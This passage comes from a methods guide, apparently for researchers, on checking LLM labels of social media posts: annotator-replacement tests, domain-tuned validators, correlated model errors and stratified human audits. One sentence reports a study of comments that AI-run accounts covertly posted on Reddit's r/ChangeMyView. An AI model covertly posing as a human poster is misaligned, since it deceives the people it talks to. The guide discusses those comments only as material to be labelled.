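| Ben | 10 | 7 | 83 | 0.03 | 0.0023 | 0.0182 | Yes |
| Chloe | 10 | 1 | 89 | 0.09 | 0.032 | 0.0273 | No |

For Ada, the standard deviation is 0.491, so $t = (-0.04 - 0.15)/0.0491 = -3.87$.

The thresholds come from the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which keeps the expected share of false wins at or below 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and, with three tests, compares the $i$-th with

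$$\frac{i}{3} \times \frac{0.05}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3}} = 0.0091\,i$$

Chloe's p-value would be significant in a single test but is above the corrected threshold. The model wins against two of the three students, so it passes.

The model passes only because of the allowance. With the crowd-worker allowance of 0.1, it would beat only Ada on the same labels and would fail. With no allowance, it would beat none of the annotators. Calderon and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten real datasets, where almost every model passed with an allowance above 0.3 and almost all failed with one below 0.05. Researchers should therefore choose and justify the allowance before they see the results.

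The choice of annotators matters too, because a model can pass by beating poor ones. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed with each other and, if agreement is low, to use a small allowance and more posts.

A model can also pass the test without ever detecting a rare class. Suppose 5 of 100 posts are sarcastic and all three annotators label every post correctly. A model that always answers "not sarcastic" contradicts them on only five posts, so $\bar{d}$ is 0.05 and the model counts as beating all three annotators with an allowance of 0.1. Chatbots that gave nearly every Bengali comment the default label could pass in the same way. The proposed correction weights each post by the inverse of its majority label's frequency. The five sarcastic posts together then count as much as the other 95, and the model fails.

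The standard test also favours the majority's view. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model which always returns the majority label gets the highest possible score. For hate speech, they suggest giving more weight to posts that a single annotator flagged, or to annotators from the affected group. Another version of the test, for expert labels, compares how well the model and several non-experts match one expert. Replacing the expert's label with that of the post's author would show whether the model recognises intended sarcasm better than ordinary readers do.

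### What AltRA-Test changes

The original test requires the same people to label many of the same posts, which rarely happens in crowdsourced datasets. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, for example, each worker labelled only about 17 posts. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version that requires at least three labels per post but doesn't require a record of who gave them.

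AltRA-Test compares two panels. The computer draws a random sample of posts, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each. It then makes a copy in which the model's label replaces one of the three. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement in the human panel ($\alpha_h$) and in the mixed panel ($\alpha_m$). The model may lower agreement by at most a margin:

$$\varepsilon = 0.1 \times (1 - \alpha_h)$$

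The computer repeats this several hundred times. The model passes if $\alpha_m - \alpha_h + \varepsilon$ is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions. This is a non-inferiority test, so the model can be worse than a typical annotator, but by no more than the margin. If human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha must stay above roughly 0.56. The model in the example above that always answers "not sarcastic" would fail because alpha corrects for chance.

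Omar and colleagues ran the test on 20 datasets with 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and versions of GPT-5.6. With each model's best prompt, 47% of the model-dataset combinations passed. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best prompt using the same data. The table shows the results for five text tasks with 11 models each, and for the older test with an allowance of 0.1.

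| Task | Human alpha | Passed alternative annotator test | Passed AltRA-Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 11 | 11 |
| Abuse of chatbots | 0.71 | 4 | 3 |
| Hate speech (Measuring Hate Speech) | 0.53 | Not applicable | 0 |
| Irony | 0.20 | 0 | 9 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 0.20 | 9 | 4 |

Even the small models passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews. No model passed on hate speech, although Gemini came close, with an alpha of 0.51 for the mixed panel. The two tests give similar results where people agree well, but they conflict on irony and safety. The older test is hard to pass when annotators are inconsistent, so its zero for irony may mean that there was too little data for a conclusion. A researcher with an irony dataset could still get either result, depending on which test they chose.

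### Where a pass means little

Low human agreement makes AltRA-Test easier to pass, because the margin grows with disagreement. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that assigned labels at random never passed when human alpha was above 0.1. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% of runs when alpha was below 0.05. They recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Community members' labels for reclaimed uses of the n-word would not qualify, because their alpha was −0.03. Even at 0.2 the margin is 0.08, so a model could lower the panel's agreement by up to two-fifths and still pass.

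Neither test can detect errors that people and the model share. If annotators and an LLM both mistake African American English for hostility, the model's labels will match the panel's and may even raise the panel's agreement, which would look like evidence that the model is better than a human annotator.

A model can also pass by matching the largest group of annotators. The safety dataset in the table has labels from 123 people, divided into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when all annotators were pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13 groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. These failures were narrow, and running 13 tests makes a chance failure more likely, so they are weak evidence of bias against this group's view. But they show that passing for the whole pool doesn't guarantee passing for each group within it.

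### From one annotator to a million posts

Passing either test suggests that a model's label is about as useful as one more person's, but it doesn't show that the model can safely label a million posts alone.

The model in the worked example contradicted all three students on 10 of 100 posts. Suppose all ten were sarcastic complaints that it labelled by their literal meaning. The model would still pass, because the test counts how often it loses but ignores the direction of its errors. At the same rate, it would make about 100,000 such errors in a million posts, and the measured share of sarcastic posts would be roughly 10 percentage points too low.

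A team of people would be less likely to make this particular error at such a scale. Suppose annotators' personal standards differ, so that the share of posts they would label negative varies between them with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If $K$ people each label an equal, randomly chosen part of the collection, their personal leanings partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the team's total is

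$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{K}}$$

With a $\sigma$ of 6 percentage points and 36 annotators, this is 1 point. A single model that is typical of these annotators would pass as a fair replacement for any one of them, but it applies one standard to every post, so its figure would typically be off by about 6 points, however many posts it labels.

This advantage applies only to errors that differ between annotators. If the whole team misreads a dialect, adding annotators won't help, and the team may do no better than the model. Using several models doesn't reliably reduce errors either, because models often make the same mistakes, as the four that labelled HateCheck did with personal insults.

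A pass on a small sample also shows little about how a model handles rare kinds of post. If 2% of posts are abusive, a random sample of 100 will contain about two abusive posts, and perhaps neither will be aimed at women. A model that misses every attack on women could pass either test on that sample.

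## Domain-tuned models as a second check

A domain-tuned validator is a smaller model, trained on human-labelled posts of the relevant kind, that researchers use to check the general-purpose model's labels. It can label the whole collection, including rare posts that a small human sample might miss. Researchers can then have people review the posts where the two models disagree.

### A sentiment model for tweets

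Twitter-RoBERTa is a widely used example. Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020), in *TweetEval*, built the original version in three steps:

1. They took RoBERTa-base, a general model of written English.
2. They trained it further on 60 million unlabelled tweets. In this kind of training a model fills in hidden words, so it can pick up slang and hashtags without any human labels.
3. They added an output layer with one output per label, then trained the whole model on 45,389 tweets that people had labelled positive, neutral or negative.

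The second step took eight or nine days on eight graphics processors and cost about $4,000. It raised the sentiment score only from 71.3 to 72.6 out of 100, so a project that needs a validator for a new kind of post can often skip this step, though the human labels are harder to do without. The finished model costs almost nothing to use, because anyone can download it and run it on an ordinary computer.

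*TimeLMs* (Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues, 2022) repeated the process with 124 million tweets posted up to the end of 2021. The resulting model's recall averaged 73.7% over the three classes, so it misses about a quarter of the tweets in a typical class. Its labels can be used as a second opinion but not as reference labels.

The model outputs a probability for each of the three labels, and researchers usually keep the most probable one. Cardiff NLP's *Twitter-roBERTa-base for Sentiment Analysis* (2022), the documentation for the updated model, includes the example "Covid cases are increasing fast!", which the model labels negative with a probability of 0.72. The news is bad, but the writer expresses no clear attitude. An LLM given a codebook about the writer's feelings might reasonably label the post neutral, and the two labels would then differ because they measure different things.

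### Finding the posts to check

The cross-check has four steps:

1. Fix the version of each model and label every post with both.
2. Tabulate the two sets of labels against each other, for the whole collection and for each topic, dialect or target group that the study will compare.
3. Give people the disagreements, or a random sample of each type of disagreement if there are too many.
4. Mix in a random share of the agreements, and hide both models' labels from the reviewers.

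Here are invented results for 10,000 posts about a bus company:

| LLM labeller | Validator: positive | Validator: neutral | Validator: negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3,400 | 500 | 100 |
| Neutral | 300 | 2,500 | 200 |
| Negative | 500 | 300 | 2,200 |

The models agree on 81% of the posts. The 500 posts that the LLM labelled negative and the validator labelled positive are worth reviewing early, because one model's label is the opposite of the correct one. Many may be sarcastic complaints that the LLM labelled correctly and the validator labelled by their literal wording.

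Suppose the reviewers also check a random sample of 405 of the 8,100 agreements and find 20 wrong labels. That suggests about 400 of the agreements have wrong labels, and the reviewers would have missed all of them by checking only the disagreements.

Comparing only the models' totals would not be enough. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) ran Twitter-RoBERTa and GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, on tweets that mention scientific papers. The models gave similar shares of neutral and positive tweets, but Twitter-RoBERTa labelled 7.7% negative and GPT-4o-mini 13.2%. A study of hostility to science would find about 70% more of it with GPT-4o-mini. The similar totals for neutral and positive tweets don't show that the models gave those labels to the same tweets.

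### Whether tuned models are still more accurate

Tuned models no longer generally outperform prompted LLMs on sentiment. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) compared prompted LLMs with a BERT-like model trained on a large set of human sentiment labels. Most of the LLMs matched or beat it, and only GPT-3.5 Turbo and a reduced version of DeepSeek-R1 were consistently worse. The tuned models beat most of the LLMs on topic and genre, where the labels follow specific guidelines.

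Tuned models still seem to do better on emotion. In *Semantically Enriching Investor Micro-blogs for Opinion-Aware Emotion Analysis* (2026), RoBERTa had a macro-F1 of 48.1 on investors' posts, compared with 30.1 for GPT-5 and 30.6 for GPT-5-mini, both from 2025. GPT-5's F1 for disgust was only 6.4. Ibrahim and Zaki also found that RoBERTa did better on emotion than the best LLM of September 2026.

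The results are closer for anxiety. In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, Huynh and Pham (2026) tested models on Reddit posts, labelling each post by the forum it appeared in. Claude Sonnet 5, given no examples, had an F1 of 0.846 for anxiety. MentalBERT, a 110-million-parameter model that they tuned on such posts, had 0.831, and GPT-5.6-luna had 0.806.

Other tasks give mixed results. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026), a study of how texts portray people, GPT-5.2 beat a tuned tweet model at labelling sociability in broad categories but did comparatively badly on competence. For hate speech, *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reports that tuned models like BERT still dominate the benchmarks, although several of the studies it cites predate current LLMs.

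On stance, a tuned sentiment model is a poor substitute for an LLM. *Stay Tuned* (Griswold, Robbins and Pollard, 2025) compared models on tweets about Joe Biden and Donald Trump from around the 2020 election. Two people scored each tweet's stance from −1 to 1. With a simple stance prompt, GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) produced scores that had a correlation of 0.78 with the human average, while SiEBERT, a sentiment model based on RoBERTa, reached at most 0.54 without further training. A RoBERTa model tuned on TweetEval did worse than the models in the main comparison.

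The gap is partly due to the mismatch between sentiment and stance. Griswold and colleagues also removed emojis from the tweets, which may have removed useful cues for the tweet model. Training the small models on 200 human-scored tweets per candidate did not improve them significantly, but 200 is very few compared with TweetEval's 45,389. The same training made GPT-4o the best model in the study, though its lead over GPT-4o with a more detailed prompt was often not significant.

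A validator doesn't have to be as accurate as the LLM it checks. Suppose an LLM is wrong on 5% of posts in a yes-or-no task, a validator is wrong on 20%, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on

$$0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.20 = 23\%$$

of posts. The first term is the LLM's errors, so reviewing the disagreements finds four-fifths of them. The price is that the LLM was right in 19 of every 23 posts that people review. A validator that is wrong on only 5% of posts would cut the reviewing to 9.5% of the collection and find 95% of the LLM's errors. Both calculations depend on the errors being unrelated.

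### Why agreement is not proof

Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the error rates of two labellers on a yes-or-no task, and let $c$ be the share of posts that both get wrong. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of posts on which they agree is

$$A = 1 - e_1 - e_2 + 2c$$

If each labeller is wrong on 10% of posts, the possibilities include these:

| | Unrelated errors | Half the errors shared | All errors shared |
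|---|---|---|---|
| Models agree | 82% | 90% | 100% |
| Models agree on the wrong label | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Wrong labels left after people settle the disagreements | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Neither model is more accurate in the last column than in the first. Agreement rises because more of their errors fall on the same posts, which makes the cross-check less useful even though its result looks better. If the errors overlapped completely, the models would never disagree, and reviewing disagreements would catch none of the errors.

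Disagreement between the two models is more informative than agreement. When they label a post differently, at least one must be wrong, so if they disagree on 18% of posts, their average error rate is at least 9%. Agreement sets no upper limit on the error rate because both models can give the same wrong label.

Two models' errors can overlap even if neither model has influenced the other. Suppose 10% of posts are sarcastic, and each model mislabels 90% of these but only 1% of the rest. Each model is then wrong on about 10% of all posts. If their errors are otherwise unrelated, both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 8.1% of posts, about eight times the share in the first column.

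### Why two models make the same mistakes

A second model isn't an independent check if it learned from the same data as the first. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Detoxify, a toxicity classifier that anyone can download, was trained on data from competitions run by Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective. Both classifiers therefore reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

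The LLM and Twitter-RoBERTa may also have learned the same benchmark labels. TweetEval has been public since 2020, so its tweets and labels may be in the LLM's training data. Revising a prompt until the LLM scores well on TweetEval also pulls its output toward those labels. If the original annotators took some sarcastic tweets literally, both models could learn to make the same mistake.

Very different models may still rely on the same cue. In Huynh and Pham's data, 69.3% of the posts from the anxiety forum contain the word "anxiety" or a variant. When they deleted the names of conditions from the posts and retested five models, ranging from a word-counting classifier to GPT-5.6-luna, all five scored 8.6 to 25.4 points lower. A 3-billion-parameter language model that they had tuned on the forum posts dropped the most, and the prompted LLM dropped the least. Any two of these models might make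 the same mistake and label "My sister studies anxiety in mice" as coming from an anxious person.

A shared developer can have a similar effect. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* compared hate speech detectors on two sets of machine-written texts. TweetHate, a detector tuned on tweets, did best on the set with human labels. OpenAI's moderation model came first on every measure on the set labelled by GPT-5-mini, and the study attributes this to the labeller and the detector both being OpenAI models. The two sets also contained different texts, so the labels may not fully explain the result. Still, an OpenAI moderation model is a questionable check on a GPT labeller. A second LLM is also questionable, because four LLMs shared errors on HateCheck.

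### What validators get wrong

Sarcasm is a concern with Twitter-RoBERTa because its sentiment training doesn't include recognising sarcasm. Shroff (2026), in *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, ran the model on 3,468 tweets whose authors had said whether they were being sarcastic. Its average confidence (the probability it gave its chosen label) was 0.741 for the 867 sarcastic tweets and 0.770 for the others.

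The difference is statistically significant but of little practical use. The published test statistic implies that in a random pair of one sarcastic and one non-sarcastic tweet, the sarcastic one would have the lower confidence only about 55% of the time. A researcher who reviewed only low-confidence tweets would therefore miss most of the sarcasm. The tweets have no sentiment labels, so the experiment doesn't show how often the model got their sentiment wrong.

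Confidence was more helpful on restaurant and service reviews from Yelp. Twitter-RoBERTa was right on 82.2% of 5,000 reviews. Its confidence was below 0.6 on 14% of them, and it was right on only 41.3% of those, compared with 88.9% of the rest. By these figures, about 54% of the errors were still in the higher-confidence reviews. Shroff chose the cut-off using the same reviews, which may make confidence look more useful than it is.

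Using a tweet model on reviews is also questionable. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) applied Twitter-RoBERTa to app store reviews, acknowledged the mismatch and added some manual checks. It describes the model as fine-tuned on 124 million tweets, but those tweets had no sentiment labels, so the description greatly overstates the amount of human labelling.

A validator for abuse labels can perform badly on texts about one group. In the HateBench re-run, only 15% of Perspective's flags on texts about gay people were right; the rest were false alarms, as described earlier. If a researcher used Perspective to check an LLM that labelled these texts correctly, reviewers would face hundreds of disagreements caused by Perspective's errors.

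The figure needs some caution because the problem did not appear in the original study's results. According to the re-run, the cause was its own cut-offs, chosen to maximise each detector's overall F1. The counts are also odd, since the re-run generated only 486 texts about each group, fewer than the 595 that Perspective supposedly flagged. The counts may come from the human-written comments that the study also tested. A cut-off that works well overall can work poorly for a particular group, so researchers should tabulate disagreements by group before trusting either model.

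Detectors can also do much worse on a different kind of text. TweetHate's F1 was 0.84 on machine-written texts but 0.66 on the human-written comments, and Perspective's fell from 0.82 to 0.48. Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It processed only the first 501 characters of a text, so it could not detect abuse at the end of a long post.

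### Models trained on the LLM's own labels

A small model trained on an LLM's labels learns to copy the LLM, including any systematic errors, so it isn't an independent check on those labels. It can be hard to distinguish from an independent validator because it may have the same architecture, cost as little to run and have a reported accuracy above 80%.

In *From Detection to Characterization*, Qi, Ito and colleagues (2026) trained small Japanese models to find ragebait, posts written to provoke anger, on the Japanese-language part of X. GPT-5.4 mini labelled tens of thousands of posts, and the researchers used 16,558 of them for training. They then combined three small models by majority vote. The combined models were 84.05% accurate on 2,000 test posts, but GPT-5.4 mini had also labelled those posts, so this figure measures how often the combined models matched its labels.

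Qi and colleagues did check GPT's labels against people. Two crowd workers each labelled 200 posts and agreed with GPT on 75.0% and 74.5% of them, and with each other on 78.5%. GPT was therefore almost as close to each person as they were to one another. The study doesn't compare the small models with people. If their departures from GPT are unrelated to GPT's departures from a human annotator, they would match that person on about

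$$0.84 \times 0.75 + 0.16 \times 0.25 = 67\%$$

of posts. The true figure could be higher or lower.

Qi and colleagues sensibly used the small models to label more than 17 million posts to save money. Using them to validate GPT would be circular, because 84% agreement would show that GPT's labels follow patterns a small model can learn, including mistaken ones such as "every angry post about politics is ragebait". The disagreements could still help to find random errors, where GPT labelled a post differently from how it usually labels similar posts.

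The quality of the LLM's labels can also vary greatly between collections. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), GPT-4o-mini missed 61% of the relevant tweets in one collection and 21% in another. The published scores imply that half the tweets in each collection were relevant, and that GPT-4o-mini labelled 24% as relevant in the first and 47% in the second. A small model trained on its labels for the first collection would probably also learn to miss most of the relevant tweets, so the two models would agree on the wrong labels.

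Hartmann and colleagues describe the same circular use of Perspective. Researchers used its scores to label training data, trained models on those labels and then graded the models with Perspective, so a model that had learned Perspective's errors was marked correct for repeating them. A validator's documentation should therefore include who or what labelled its training data. A researcher who can't find this out has no basis for treating the validator as independent.

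### How validators age

A tuned model keeps the vocabulary and topics of its training period. Loureiro and colleagues measured this by hiding each token of a tweet in turn and calculating how well a model could predict it. Their measure, pseudo-perplexity, is higher when the predictions are worse. It rose by almost 10% for tweets written a year after a model's training data ended. For a model trained up to early 2020, it was 13.7% higher by the end of 2021.

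Barbieri and colleagues' results suggest that less familiar language harms labels more on some tasks than on others. Their model's hate speech score fell from 77.8 on tweets set aside from the training collection to 52.3 on the test tweets, mainly because the test tweets came from a different period with different topics. Its sentiment score barely changed, from 73.0 to 72.6. Words such as "great" and "awful" probably stay useful for longer than the names and events that appear in a particular year's abuse.

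The widely used version of Twitter-RoBERTa was not trained on any tweets from after 2021, and its human sentiment labels come from competitions held between 2013 and 2017. Training on newer unlabelled tweets can teach a model new slang, but it doesn't add human judgements about what that slang expresses. If the model's agreement with an LLM falls over several years of posts, its age is one possible reason. Checking this requires people to label some recent posts.

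Machine-written posts could change a validator's accuracy too. When Shroff had a small Qwen model rewrite the Yelp reviews, Twitter-RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 88.0%, perhaps because the rewritten reviews were plainer. As the share of machine-written posts grows, the validator's measured accuracy could therefore rise even if it labels human-written posts no better than before.

Updating a validator can also change the labels it gives to the same text. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a standard collection of prompts, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. Researchers tracking toxicity across that update could have mistaken that fall for a real improvement in behaviour.

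According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that new projects use downloadable models with clear version numbers. A project that later replaces its validator can run the old and new versions on the same posts to separate changes in the posts from changes in the model.

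## Drawing and reading a human audit sample

A second model can help researchers find wrong labels, but they need people to measure how many a collection contains. Researchers draw a human audit sample, a set of posts chosen from the collection by a known random procedure, and have people label it. Comparing these labels with the LLM's gives estimates of the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the true prevalence. Who should label the sample depends on the research question, as described earlier.

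### Rules for the design

Every post needs a known, nonzero chance of entering the sample. If some posts can't be picked, the audit shows nothing about them. Relying on users to report errors breaks this rule. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) tested an LLM tool that removes race-related details from police reports before California prosecutors read them. Offices that used the tool in 2025 reported incomplete removal in 0.7% of documents, while the audit found it in 3.3% of a benchmark set, even though it tested an improved version. The documents differed, and the audit counted one missed word as a failure, but prosecutors who weren't looking for errors probably overlooked some.

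Annotators shouldn't see the LLM's labels or each other's. In *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), which used LLMs to classify news articles, three raters worked without seeing either, for at most two hours a day so that their attention wouldn't fade. The annotators also shouldn't have helped write the prompt. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), the LLM agreed more closely with the rater who had adapted the codebook into the prompt than with the other rater.

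At least two people should label each post, because with only one, a human mistake looks the same as a model error. A third person can settle disagreements, but the researcher should report the level of agreement from before then, because settling them can change the results a lot. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to pushy users, the author ruled on three people's labels after comparing them with machine labels, and agreement among the human labels (alpha) rose from 0.46 to 0.79. The study acknowledges that the higher figure largely measures one person's consistency. Four of six LLM labellers had passed a test like the alternative annotator test against the original human labels, but none passed against the revised ones.

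The final test needs posts that the researcher didn't use to improve the prompt. Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts on the same 200 posts, and each has a true accuracy of 80%. If the prompts' errors were unrelated, the best one would score about 85% by luck. Prompts for the same model tend to share errors, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) revised its codebooks on one sample and tested them on another, with about 100 documents per class where the collection had enough. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) checked its labels on the same 400 posts that had shaped its codebook, and warns that the results don't estimate the error in the full collection. Reposts and replies from one thread should all go into the same sample, or the final test will contain near-copies of posts the researcher has already studied.

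A new model version, prompt, topic or period requires a new audit. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found that small choices such as the model or the phrasing of a prompt could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points on tasks from business research. Walia and colleagues used errors they found while testing their tool to help cut its failure rate by nearly 80%, so the earlier error rates no longer describe the tool. Accuracy can also change when the configuration stays fixed but the posts change. ChatGPT, for example, was less accurate on newer tweets about content moderation.

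### Why a simple random sample fails for rare classes

A simple random sample gives every post the same chance of selection. It works well for estimating overall accuracy but poorly for estimating the miss rate of a rare class, because that rate is calculated only from posts that belong to the class, and the sample will usually contain few of them.

If 5% of posts are hateful, a random sample of 500 contains about 25 hateful ones. Suppose the LLM misses 30% of them. The 95% margin of error is about

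$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{25}} \approx 0.18$$

so the true miss rate could be anywhere from 12% to 48%. Getting within 5 points would take about 320 hateful posts, and therefore a random sample of roughly 6,500.

Common sample-size formulas can yield too few examples of a rare class because they are designed to estimate overall accuracy. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a study of English grammar, recommends a sample large enough to measure accuracy to within 1 percentage point, or about 1,475 texts if the expected accuracy is 96%. If 5% of posts were hateful, a sample of that size would contain about 74 hateful posts. If the model missed 30% of them, the estimated miss rate would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The study also divides its sample among decades and genres in proportion to their size, which makes the sample resemble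 the collection but adds no extra examples of a rare class.

### A stratified audit

Stratified sampling divides the collection into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. The simplest strata are the posts the LLM flagged and the posts it didn't.

In an invented collection of 100,000 posts, an LLM flags 8,000 as hateful. Annotators label 250 flagged posts and 250 unflagged ones.

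| Stratum | Posts | Audited | Hateful in audit | Posts each one represents | Estimated hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 250 | 150 | 32 | 4,800 |
| Not flagged | 92,000 | 250 | 5 | 368 | 1,840 |
| Total | 100,000 | 500 | 155 | | 6,640 |

The fifth column gives the weights. Each audited flagged post stands for 8,000 / 250 = 32 posts, and each unflagged one stands for 92,000 / 250 = 368. Without the weights, the audit would suggest that 31% of posts are hateful (155 of 500) and that the LLM found 97% of them (150 of 155). With the weights, the estimated prevalence is 6.6% and the estimated recall is

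$$\frac{150 \times 32}{150 \times 32 + 5 \times 368} = \frac{4{,}800}{6{,}640} \approx 72\%$$

The LLM's own figure for prevalence was 8%. Its 3,200 estimated false alarms outnumber its 1,840 estimated misses.

The recall estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only five posts. Finding 5 hateful posts in 250 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.65% to 4.6%, so the LLM could have missed between 600 and 4,240 hateful posts. Even if exactly 60% of its flags are right, its recall could be anywhere from roughly 53% to 89%. One more or one fewer hateful post in the unflagged sample would have moved the estimate by about 4 points.

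Using two annotators is especially important here because each post in the unflagged sample counts 368 times. A single annotator who mistakenly labels 1% of harmless posts hateful would add two or three false cases to that sample. If two annotators make such mistakes independently, only about 1 harmless post in 10,000 will be mislabelled by both.

Splitting the audit equally between strata is convenient, but Neyman allocation, the standard rule for estimating a total, is more efficient. It gives each stratum a share of the audit proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the human label within it. For a yes-or-no label with a true share of $p$, that standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Here the products are 8,000 × 0.49 = 3,920 for flagged posts and 92,000 × 0.14 = 12,880 for unflagged posts, so about 117 of the 500 audited posts should be flagged and 383 unflagged.

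| Design, 500 audited posts | Margin of error for the number of hateful posts |
|---|---|
| Simple random sample | ±2,180 |
| 250 flagged, 250 unflagged | ±1,670 |
| 117 flagged, 383 unflagged | ±1,470 |

The rule requires a rough estimate of $p$ in each stratum before the audit begins, which usually means labelling a small pilot sample first. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a formula for the number of human reviews a project needs. That formula also requires a pilot, to estimate the correlation between human and LLM labels.

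### Extra strata for likely errors

Most of the unflagged posts in the example are ordinary remarks that no one would call hateful. An audit can learn more by separating them from the posts most likely to be misses. Suppose 6,000 of the unflagged posts contain a slur or a known coded phrase, or were flagged by a domain-tuned validator. The researcher keeps the same sample of flagged posts and audits 580 unflagged ones:

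| Stratum | Posts | Audited | Hateful in audit | Posts each one represents | Estimated hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged, suspicious | 6,000 | 150 | 36 | 40 | 1,440 |
| Not flagged, other | 86,000 | 430 | 2 | 200 | 400 |

The estimate is again 1,840 missed posts and 72% recall, but the range for recall is now roughly 62% to 78%. A sample of 580 drawn from all the unflagged posts together would have given a range of about 60% to 83%.

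A crude list of suspicious phrases makes the audit less efficient but doesn't bias the estimates, because the researcher samples at random within every stratum and weights the results. Leaving out the large "other" stratum would bias them. Even if annotators had found no hateful posts among the 430 sampled from that stratum, its true rate could be as high as about 3 / 430 = 0.7%, or 600 posts.

Other strata suit other errors:

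- For sarcasm, a researcher can oversample posts labelled positive that mention something few people welcome, such as a cancelled train, and posts on which the LLM and a validator disagree.
- For reclaimed slurs and counter-speech, flagged posts that contain a slur or quotation marks are a good place to look for false alarms.
- For dialect, the audit needs flagged and unflagged posts in each dialect, because it has to measure false alarms in both.
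- For target groups, it needs flagged and unflagged posts about each group that the study will compare.

Each post should belong to only one stratum, so a post that contains a slur and is written in African American English needs either a rule that assigns it to one stratum or a separate stratum for the combination.

Comparing groups takes far more labels than measuring one overall rate. Even if a study could sample truly abusive posts directly, it would need about 200 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that an LLM misses 10% of the abuse aimed at one group and 20% of that aimed at another. A study that can't get that many can still run an identity-swap test, which uses templates with known labels, but it shouldn't present an audit with a dozen abusive posts per group as evidence of equal treatment.

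### A balanced audit of GPT-5's sentiment labels

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media*, used GPT-5, a 2025 model, to label the sentiment of financial tweets in English, Spanish, Japanese and Turkish. They checked the labels on 2,700 tweets, half labelled positive and half negative in each language. Three research collaborators labelled these tweets without seeing GPT-5's answers. GPT-5 matched the majority of the three on 80% of tweets, while pairs of collaborators agreed with each other on 67% to 71%.

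The audit's strengths include blinded annotators, three labels per tweet and plenty of negative examples. However, the comparison with people slightly favours GPT-5, because a majority vote is less noisy than one person's labels. If the annotators' errors were independent, a fourth person as good as the other three would match the majority on about 75% of tweets, which is still below GPT-5's rate.

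What the 80% can't show is whether GPT-5 found the right amount of negative sentiment. Only about 20% of the posts in the full data are negative according to their labels, but negative tweets make up half of the audit. These invented possibilities all give 80% agreement in a balanced sample:

| Positive labels that are right | Negative labels that are right | True negative share if 20% are labelled negative |
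|---|---|---|
| 95% | 65% | 17% |
| 80% | 80% | 32% |
| 65% | 95% | 47% |

In the last row, for example, the true negative share is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.35 = 47%. A researcher who reported 20% would miss more than half of the negative posts.

Balancing the sample is fine, since it is a form of stratification, but the published result lacks the separate agreement figures for positive and negative labels that readers need to weight the two halves back to their real sizes in each language. The annotators also had to choose between positive and negative, so the audit doesn't show how many tweets were really neutral. This matters less for the emoji study, whose main purpose is to compare classifiers on balanced data, than it would for a study of how investors feel.

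*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) also audited LLM labels with a class-balanced sample, in this case labels for risky chatbot responses, and reports 92.4% agreement. It warns that this figure describes the targeted sample, not the overall accuracy of the labels. *The As-If Machine* avoided this problem by auditing 100 responses drawn at random and 100 from a sample enriched with a rare class, then reporting agreement for the random part separately. Each rater found only 9 to 13 examples of the class in that part, so the agreement estimate was representative but imprecise.

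### Marking a machine's labels as wrong

Some audits ask people to correct the model's labels instead of labelling posts from scratch. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) studied 1,532 comments that AI-run accounts had covertly posted on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum. Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, labelled the comments for eight kinds of biased reasoning, such as confirmation bias. Two annotators then reviewed about 400 of its labels and marked the ones they thought were wrong. Each annotator's reference labels were the model's labels with the marked ones reversed.

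By this standard, Llama was 94.7% accurate according to one annotator and 96.0% according to the other. The kappa between the annotators was 0.835. But the published figures for the eight categories imply that one annotator marked 21 labels as wrong and the other marked 16, with only 2 labels in common. Marking labels at random at those rates would have produced about one match. The annotators therefore hardly agreed on which labels were wrong, and the high kappa comes almost entirely from labels that neither challenged.

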